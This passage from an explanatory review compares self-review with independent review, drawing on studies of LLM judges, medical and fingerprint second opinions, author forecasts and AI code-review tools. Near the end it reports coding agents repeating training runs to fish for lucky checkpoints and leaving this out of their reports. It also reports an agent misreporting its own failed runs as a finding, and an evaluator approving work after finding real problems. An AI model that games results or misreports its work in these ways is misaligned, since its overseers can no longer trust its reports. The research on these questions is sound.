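| An automatic, fully accurate report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Advice from the uninformed judge lowered the models' scores on instructions and questions below their starting point. In the unrounded figures, maths scores fell as much as question scores, but the fall in maths could be due to chance.

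In the instruction task, models that read the uninformed judge's advice fixed 90 rule violations but broke 331 rules they had been following. When they were only asked to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The advice didn't help them fix more violations, and it made them break about six times as many rules. For 185 of the 331 broken rules, the judge had wrongly complained about work that already followed the rule. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons.

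In a subset of 300 responses that went through the process repeatedly, the share of rules followed fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two, and 68% after three.

The judge in the instruction test had not seen the instruction, which would be unusual in practice. Kumar and colleagues therefore also showed the judge the user's request without its requirements on format, length and wording, as if a developer had put those in a separate system message. The share of rules followed still fell by 8 points, so even a reviewer that knows roughly what the user wanted can do harm if it doesn't know the rules.

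On factual questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source facts, which is more realistic. But the models did almost as badly when they were asked to revise without advice, so the advice may not have caused the loss. On maths, asking the model to revise without advice did the most harm, leading it to spoil 69 of its 265 correct solutions.

When the researchers replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, uninformed advice again lowered the average result on all three tasks. Informed advice now raised it on all three, by 7 points on instructions, 16 on questions and 6 on maths. The benefit of supplying the material therefore depended on the judge. Larger models might also be better than these small ones at ignoring bad advice.

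### Choosing the right material

Extra material can mislead a reviewer even when it is accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a good human-written summary alongside each news article, the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Gemini seems to have treated the human summary as the standard and flagged anything that summary left out. An article can have many good summaries, and a bug often has several good fixes, so a reviewer shown one accepted fix might reject a different one that works. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped.

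Showing a reviewer the question without the evidence can also mislead it. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers to factual questions when it saw only the answers, and 54% when it also saw the questions. The researchers suspect that the judge guessed each answer and then compared the given answer with its guess, but the two prompts also differed in wording, which may have contributed to the gap.

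In a test that varied several inputs at once, giving the reviewer the source text accounted for the improvement in finding errors. A clear statement of what counts as an error did the most to reduce false alarms, so a reviewer benefits from having both.

A reviewer may need only a small part of the evidence. When the judge saw just the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw everything, and raised slightly more false alarms. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms by about 14% and barely affected the number of errors it found. Showing the judge the wrong source was worse than adding unrelated documents to the right one. Placing the right source among ten unrelated documents lowered recall by 5 points, while replacing it with the wrong source raised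 false alarms by 69% compared with showing no source.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running their tests, many of them based on a theory of control systems. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets. The measurements are therefore more convincing than the theory, though many come from a single run with one judge.

### Showing the author's reasoning

An author's explanation can point to evidence the reviewer would otherwise miss, but it is also an argument for approving the work. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured its effect on 14 models that judged answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. The judges always saw the image and the answer. In some conditions they also saw a short justification written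 afterwards, or the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with the answer:

| Judge sees | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Cai and colleagues found that explanations made judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. On average, the judges' ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change, so they had become more lenient. Khullar and colleagues found that models were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when they rated their own patches in the conversation where they wrote them. If Cai and colleagues' result also holds for code, reading a persuasive explanation is not enough to account for that decline.

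Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, so they were not simply responding to more text. An explanation that fit the answer could overturn even a firm rejection. Of the wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted more than a third when shown a fitting explanation and 10% when shown filler.

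Not every judge became more lenient when shown a justification. With one, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5% of wrong answers (up from 28.1%) and 16.7% of right answers (down from 22.6%), so some reviewers can evidently use an explanation to judge better.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, also found large differences between judges. In one test, ten models judged Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, with or without the full reasoning behind them. Only 23% of the answers were right. For four of the judges, the published figures work out as follows:

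| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Right answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept almost everything, but it helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it. Tu and colleagues take results like this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning to find errors.

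But the table suggests that Claude mainly became stricter. It caught many more wrong answers but also rejected nearly half of the right ones. Because most answers in this test were wrong, a stricter judge would be correct more often even if it were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The standard signal-detection measure of this ability, calculated from the table's figures, is lower for all four judges when they are shown the reasoning. For the three stronger judges, the drop is small enough to be due to chance, since only 116 of the answers were right.

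When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made all the judges, even the strong ones, accept more of them. Judges also reacted to features of the reasoning that had no bearing on the answer. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of one set of answers when it saw the original reasoning, but 18.4% after the researchers inserted a few true but irrelevant facts at the start of that reasoning.

One further test bears directly on the choice between the same session and a fresh one. Tu and colleagues had three Qwen3 models judge their answers immediately after writing them, then had fresh copies judge answers from the same models:

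| Model | Answers accepted in the same session | By a fresh copy with the reasoning | By a fresh copy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

For the two smaller models, a fresh copy that read the author's reasoning was as lenient as the author. Opening a new session made a difference only when the reasoning was left out. The largest model's fresh copies were more lenient than the author with or without the reasoning. These models are fairly small and gave their verdicts without thinking first, so stronger reviewers may behave differently. Still, a developer who pastes the author's whole explanation into a new session may lose much of the benefit of opening one.

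### Showing an earlier verdict

A bare verdict can influence a reviewer even though it gives them no argument to examine. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, tested this with 149 pathologists who specialise in skin. Each diagnosed slides from 18 biopsies, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, then diagnosed the same slides again at least a year later. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, nobody told them they had seen the slides before.

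In the second round, the pathologists saw another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of the cases. The researchers had chosen real diagnoses that were either more or less severe than the pathologist's own first one. Compared with when they saw no other diagnosis, pathologists were 1.52 times as likely to raise theirs when they saw a more severe one, and 1.38 times as likely to lower it when they saw a less severe one. The pattern was similar among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

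Some pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but the study's design made this more likely than it would be in practice. The diagnosis they were shown always differed from their own, so every pathologist who started out right saw a wrong diagnosis. In ordinary work, the first doctor is often right, and a second doctor may benefit from giving weight to that opinion.

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, found that hiding earlier diagnoses from later reviewers made no real difference to overall accuracy. They compared groups of three pathologists who worked independently with groups in which the second and third saw the earlier diagnoses. A group's diagnosis was usually the majority's. A single pathologist was right 65.3% of the time, the independent groups 69.2%, and the groups that saw earlier diagnoses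 69.9%.

Seeing earlier opinions made agreement among the pathologists a less reliable sign of a correct diagnosis. When the group's diagnosis was wrong, all three pathologists had agreed in 19.0% of cases if they worked independently and 29.9% if they saw the earlier opinions. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 12% of the time in the independent groups and 15% in the groups that saw earlier opinions. Pathologists who could see that they agreed with both colleagues were also more confident, even when all three were wrong. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second doctor make an independent diagnosis first, then discuss any disagreement with the first doctor.

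Forensic laboratories must also decide how much to tell a second examiner who verifies a fingerprint comparison. In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for potential contextual bias effects during the verification stage*, found that outside information could sway fingerprint specialists during verification, though less than it swayed people with no training.

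*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that in 8.8% of comparisons between prints from the same finger, examiners wrongly said the prints came from different fingers. It estimates that a second examiner working independently would disagree with about 81% of these errors. When the examiners who had made the errors compared the same prints again months later, they reached a different decision 69.9% of the time. A second examiner was therefore somewhat more likely to catch an error than the original examiner was after a long break. Part of the reason is that a few weak examiners made many of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be better at the job.

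In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it tends to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. They describe a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of disagreement were about five times as high when the second examiner was blind. More disagreement doesn't prove that the blind examiners were more often right, and Scurich and Albright say researchers still need to establish how well blind verification works.

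The effect in the firearms study was larger when the first examiner had higher status, so knowing who reached a verdict can give it extra weight. Identity alone seems to matter less, at least to models, since telling them who wrote a patch barely changed their ratings in Khullar and colleagues' tests. A reviewer who has the artifact and the evidence loses little by not knowing the author's name.

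### Asking the author what it did

An author can leave out its verdict and still tell the reviewer what it did, for example "I did not run the slow test" or "I wrote this figure from memory". Research on models' confessions covers statements like these. They differ from a verdict such as "the patch is safe" because the reviewer can often check them against a record, and they leave the reviewer to decide whether the work is good enough.

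A truthful report can even expose a mistake the author doesn't recognise. The programmer who thinks Saturday is day 6 will honestly say that the weekend check is correct, which gives the reviewer false reassurance. But if asked what the check does, the same programmer will say that it treats days numbered 6 and above as the weekend, and a reviewer who knows how Python numbers the days will see the bug.

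Programmers already pass on some of this knowledge when they describe a proposed change. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, examined 80,000 proposed changes and found that developers particularly value an explanation of the purpose and the code. The programmer who wrote the change often knows its purpose best, and can state it without claiming that the code achieves it.

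Specific feedback is useful only if it is accurate. Kumar and colleagues compared forms of feedback in their instruction task, this time always from a judge that had seen the instruction. When the feedback was only a score from 1 to 5, the share of rules followed rose by 3.6 percentage points, less than the 5.9 points from simply asking for a revision. A fully accurate list of broken rules raised it by 7.4 points. But when the judge made its own list, the gain was only 1.3 points, because the judge wrongly listed about 60% of the rules that the response had followed.

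An author's report could be unreliable in a similar way. The author may not mention a shortcut it took, or its software may have deleted that part of the conversation. Where a record exists, such as test output or a list of the commands the author ran, the developer can give the reviewer that instead. The author's report is most useful for things that no record shows, such as how it interpreted an ambiguous request.

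## Records of review in working organisations and deployed AI tools

Conferences, software teams and AI companies keep records of how people and models judge finished work. The work is real, with no planted errors. But nobody assigns authors and reviewers at random, so a difference between their judgments may come from the work, or from their skills and incentives.

### Forecasts for papers and circus acts

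In 2021, a few days after the paper deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, the organisers asked authors how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers. They told authors in the question that it had accepted about 21% of papers over the past four years. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) analysed the 9,907 answers in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. The median forecast was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

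The authors would have made more accurate forecasts if they had given every paper a 25% chance of acceptance, whatever its content. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Even the most senior group, researchers invited by the conference to oversee the reviewing, scored 0.33.

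Papers with forecasts of up to 35% were accepted about as often as their authors expected, but above 35%, a higher forecast didn't correspond to a higher acceptance rate. More than 85% of the forecasts were 40% or higher, so most of them were of very little use for predicting which papers would be accepted. Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would therefore not have solved the problem.

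The survey doesn't distinguish an author's opinion of a paper from the author's opinion of the reviewers. An author might rate a paper accurately and still expect too much of a noisy review process. When two separate committees judged the same papers that year, they reached different decisions on 23% of them. This noise helps explain why high forecasts were uninformative, but not why they were so high. Authors gave only 27% of the possible forecasts, and some may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. The survey also has no forecasts from strangers, who might have been too hopeful about the same papers as well.

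Justin Berg's *Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (2016) compares people's forecasts for their own work with their forecasts for other people's. Berg asked 339 circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the predictions against the reactions of 13,248 audience members. People who created acts predicted the success of other people's new acts more accurately than managers did, but they were no more accurate than managers about their own.

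The creators evidently had useful expertise, but something about their own acts kept them from using it. Berg's field data can't identify the cause. Performers may be too fond of their acts or have staked their careers on them. The acts themselves may also explain the difference, since people judged different acts as creators than as outsiders. Popularity is also a matter of taste, so misjudging it is different from missing a fault. Still, the most accurate forecasts came from people who did the same kind of work but hadn't made the act in question, which is roughly the position of a fellow programmer reviewing a patch.

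### Rankings, which leave no room for general leniency

Authors who overrate all their papers can still know which is best. Ranking tests this because an author can't put every paper first. The NeurIPS survey asked authors with several papers to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed almost as often (32%) as authors disagreed with the conference (34%). Some of the disagreement between authors and reviewers may therefore come from the difficulty of ranking papers.

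Citations provide a test that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors at ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference, to rank their own submissions, and then counted citations over 16 months. The data cover 797 authors and 1,527 papers. For each author, Su and colleagues compared the top-ranked paper with the bottom-ranked one, then repeated the comparison using the reviewers' final scores:

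| Average citations | Author's top choice | Author's bottom choice | Highest review score | Lowest review score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The authors' favourites drew about twice as many citations, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one author.

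Much of this depends on a few very successful papers. Among accepted papers, authors' top choices had a median of 8 citations and their bottom choices had 6. One paper had 979 citations, and its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below their other submissions. If the averages for accepted papers count it once, leaving it out would shrink the average gap for authors' rankings from about 14 citations to 10 and widen the gap for review scores from 8 to about 11, putting the reviewers slightly ahead. The rejected papers are better evidence for the authors' judgment, because none had more than 253 citations and the review scores predicted almost nothing.

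Authors can also influence how many citations their papers get by giving more talks about a favourite, releasing better software for it or building their next project on it. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after removing authors' citations of their own work, and the favourites had appeared online only four days earlier on average. But the researchers could not remove the effect of later promotion. Citations also measure influence, and an author may know which of two ideas will interest people without noticing a gap in one of the proofs.

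The rankings had no effect on decisions in 2023, so authors had little reason to misreport them. The organisers of ICML 2026 planned to use authors' rankings in their decisions for the first time. Su and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that, under certain conditions, authors do best by ranking honestly, but the 2023 data can't show how authors behave when their rankings affect decisions.

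### Engineers who log their own defects

The Personal Software Process gives a more direct record of people finding their own faults. Watts Humphrey developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Engineers review their own designs and code before testing them, and log every defect and the stage at which they found it.

Kemerer and Paulk analysed two sets of these logs, covering 371 and 246 programs, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). At the recommended pace of no more than 200 lines an hour, engineers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Slower reviews worked better even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Engineers can find many of their own mistakes when a procedure makes them look carefully.

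The true rates are probably lower, because a log includes only the defects that somebody eventually found. Suppose a program has 20 defects. The engineer finds 10 in review and 5 more in testing, and nobody notices the rest. According to the log, the review caught 10 of 15, or 67%, when it caught only half. Defects caused by misconceptions are especially likely to stay out of the log. An engineer who wrongly believes that Saturday is day 6 may repeat the mistake in the test, and the program will pass.

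The logs also contain errors. Johnson and Disney (1999) checked the records of 89 projects by ten people and found 1,539 errors. Correcting them significantly changed the calculated share of defects that engineers had caught early. Nor did any colleague review the same programs under the same conditions, and the controlled experiments on programmers lack this comparison too. The logs are good evidence that reviewing one's own code is worth the time, but they can't show whether a colleague would have found more.

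### What a colleague has to learn first

Colleagues often struggle to understand work that its author understands easily. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft and classified 570 of their review comments. Developers and managers named finding defects as the main reason for reviews, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Reviewers' main difficulty was working out why the author had made a change and how it affected the rest of the program.

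The number of comments doesn't measure how well the reviews worked. Few comments about defects could mean that the authors had already removed most defects, or that reviewers who didn't understand the code commented on its style instead. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code through the team, among other benefits, so a comment may be useful without revealing a fault.

In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) studied 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. Reviewers who had dealt with a file before made useful comments more often than newcomers to it. This suggests that fresh reviewers are less useful because they lack knowledge of the file. But teams don't assign reviews at random, so the experienced reviewers may have been given different changes. The researchers also used a program to estimate which comments were useful, partly from whether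 the code's author then changed nearby code, and an author may be quicker to act on a comment from a respected colleague.

Accountants have gone further than software teams by writing the separation into their rules. The international code of ethics for accountants describes a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants will fail to evaluate earlier work properly when they have to rely on it. The threat covers work by anyone in the same firm, so bringing in a colleague who has never seen the accounts does not necessarily remove it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from keeping the books of a public company it audits. These rules show what the profession and lawmakers consider prudent, not how much worse auditors judge their own work. They are also meant to protect public trust and prevent financial conflicts of interest, which would be good reasons to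 have them even if auditors judged their own work perfectly.

### AI products that review AI-written code

Developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, propose changes through pull requests, which other people or programs can review before anyone merges them. AI products now often write pull requests as well as review them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI coding agents between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 248,641 had at least one review by an AI product. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269. A few thousand had both kinds of review.

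Four products reviewed enough of both their own and other products' pull requests for a comparison. The average number of comments on each pull request was:

| Reviewer | Written by other products | Written by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's code. They may have been stricter with it, but they may also have raised more false alarms or reviewed code with more faults. These explanations can't be separated because the records don't show which pull requests were faulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not match the two groups of pull requests for size, programming language or project, and larger changes tend to attract more comments.

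The averages exaggerate the typical difference, because a minority of pull requests with very many comments account for much of the gap between the averages. If we pick one pull request at random from each of Copilot's two groups, the chance that the first has more comments and the chance that it has fewer differ by only about 15 percentage points. For Amazon Q, the difference is 27 points, which is still small by the usual standard.

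Codex wrote about 86% of the outside pull requests that Copilot reviewed, and Copilot wrote about 87% of those that Codex reviewed, so comparing their reviews partly tests whether the code explains the gap. If Copilot's pull requests simply needed more comments, Codex should have commented on them more than on its own pull requests, but it left almost the same number on both. Copilot may therefore be harder on its own product's code. However, the two products didn't review the same pull requests, and a project that uses Copilot for everything may differ from one that also uses Codex.

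Review comments can vary widely even without self-preference. Another reviewer, CodeRabbit, wrote none of these pull requests, and it labels many of its comments by type. On pull requests from Claude Code, 35.0% of its comments suggested restructuring code that already worked, compared with 10.5% on those from Copilot. The agents must have produced different kinds of changes or worked on different kinds of projects.

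Reviews by the same product also started later, after a median of 4.7 minutes compared with 1.2 minutes for reviews by a different product. Copilot is a slow reviewer and wrote most of the pull requests in the same-product group, which probably explains the delay. Without that explanation, the delay might count against the idea that products approve their own code too readily. Only 32% of the same-product cases had usable times, compared with 79% of the others.

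The study provides even less evidence about reviewing work in the session that produced it. A product may run several models or share a model with another product. Public records also don't show whether the reviewer could see any of the author's conversation. A test could answer these questions by having known models review the same pull requests, with planted defects and the author's identity hidden. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose experiments of this kind.

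Developers often have little choice about which kind of review they get, because it depends on their tools. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the Copilot pull requests that had an AI review, while other products reviewed nearly all the Claude Code pull requests that had one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not tell whether people had also reviewed these pull requests.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted human reviews as well, in projects with pull requests from both people and agents. Of the agents' pull requests that had any review, 57.6% had reviews only from agents, 34.3% from both people and agents, and 8.1% only from people. People left a visible review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, nearly the same as the 31% for pull requests by other people. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under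 2% on those written by people. Maintainers may read code without leaving a comment, so the total amount of human checking is unknown.

### Agents that report on their own research

Coding agents also write up experiments, and the research group Epoch AI has checked some of these reports in detail. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training models. Neither produced a method that came close to the human-written one Epoch used for comparison. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck.

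The agents knew what these repeats would do. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. The problem was visible in the transcripts, but a reviewer with only the report would have had little chance of spotting it. The agents had the knowledge that should make an author a better judge of its own work, but they didn't pass it on.

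Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Their test also can't show whether authorship made the agents less critical, because nobody asked the agents to judge another agent's repeated runs. Incentives could explain the reports equally well. Each agent's task was to beat a score, and reporting honestly would have meant admitting failure.

In another case, the agent seems to have misunderstood its own result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch's ordinary work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer might find no admission of the mistake in the transcript, but could work out what had gone wrong from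 the settings and the empty answers.

The next round of tests, a few weeks later, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An author with that preference would have no reason to adopt the better version, even when shown both.

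This is consistent with the self-preference researchers have measured in the laboratory, but here too the cause may be poor judgment instead of favouritism. A model that always scores more information as better would rate any crowded chart above a clean one, whoever drew it.

### How deployed tools divide the work

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code suggests using one session as a writer and another as a reviewer. In its example, the first session adds a limit on how often users can call a service. The second reads the resulting file and looks for unusual cases, timing problems and inconsistencies with similar code in the project. The developer then takes the reviewer's comments back to the first session. The reviewer can read the file and the surrounding project but not the conversation that produced the code. This adds work, because the second session has to read the code again. The guide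 includes no measurements of how well this works.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more elaborate system in which one agent plans an application, another builds it and a third evaluates it. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and checks it against criteria it agreed with the builder beforehand. It therefore sees the task and how the product behaves, and doesn't have to rely on the builder's account. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built the system, had noticed that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre. Rajasekaran found it easier to make a separate evaluator more sceptical than to make a builder criticise itself.

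However, a separate evaluator was not enough by itself. Early versions found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments became reasonable.

The article compares the full system with a single agent on one task, building a program for making video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the game in its program didn't respond to the player. The full system took six hours and cost $200, and its game worked. We can't tell from this comparison how much the separate evaluator contributed, because the full system also had a planner and far more time and money. A single agent with the same $200 budget might also have produced a working game.

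In March 2026, Anthropic also introduced a paid review service for pull requests. Several agents with access to the rest of the project look for bugs in parallel, and a further step is meant to filter out false alarms. Anthropic said a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, which is much less than an hour of an engineer's time but a lot for a one-line change.

After Anthropic began using the service internally, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the service finds problems people had been letting through, perhaps because they were too busy to review carefully. But a finding that nobody marked as incorrect isn't necessarily correct, and there is no count of the faults the service missed. Anthropic also didn't compare the service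 with asking the author model to review the same changes in its original session, so the benefit could come from the extra computing.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to review code. The model can search the whole project and run the code. OpenAI let it miss some faults to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This design changes the reviewer's context, training and evidence at once.

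OpenAI reported that its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its own agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. So the reviewer does find things to criticise in the agent's code. The lower figure could mean that its comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or that developers take less trouble over code they didn't write. A change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, because an agent may have made some of the changes, and models readily accept criticism.

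Some tools review actions as well as finished code. In Codex's auto-review feature, a second agent checks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists this among the standard protections for users of Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI tested the model on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour and found that it avoided unintended consequences better with the standard protections switched on. Those protections also include a policy on when the model must ask for confirmation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the second agent.
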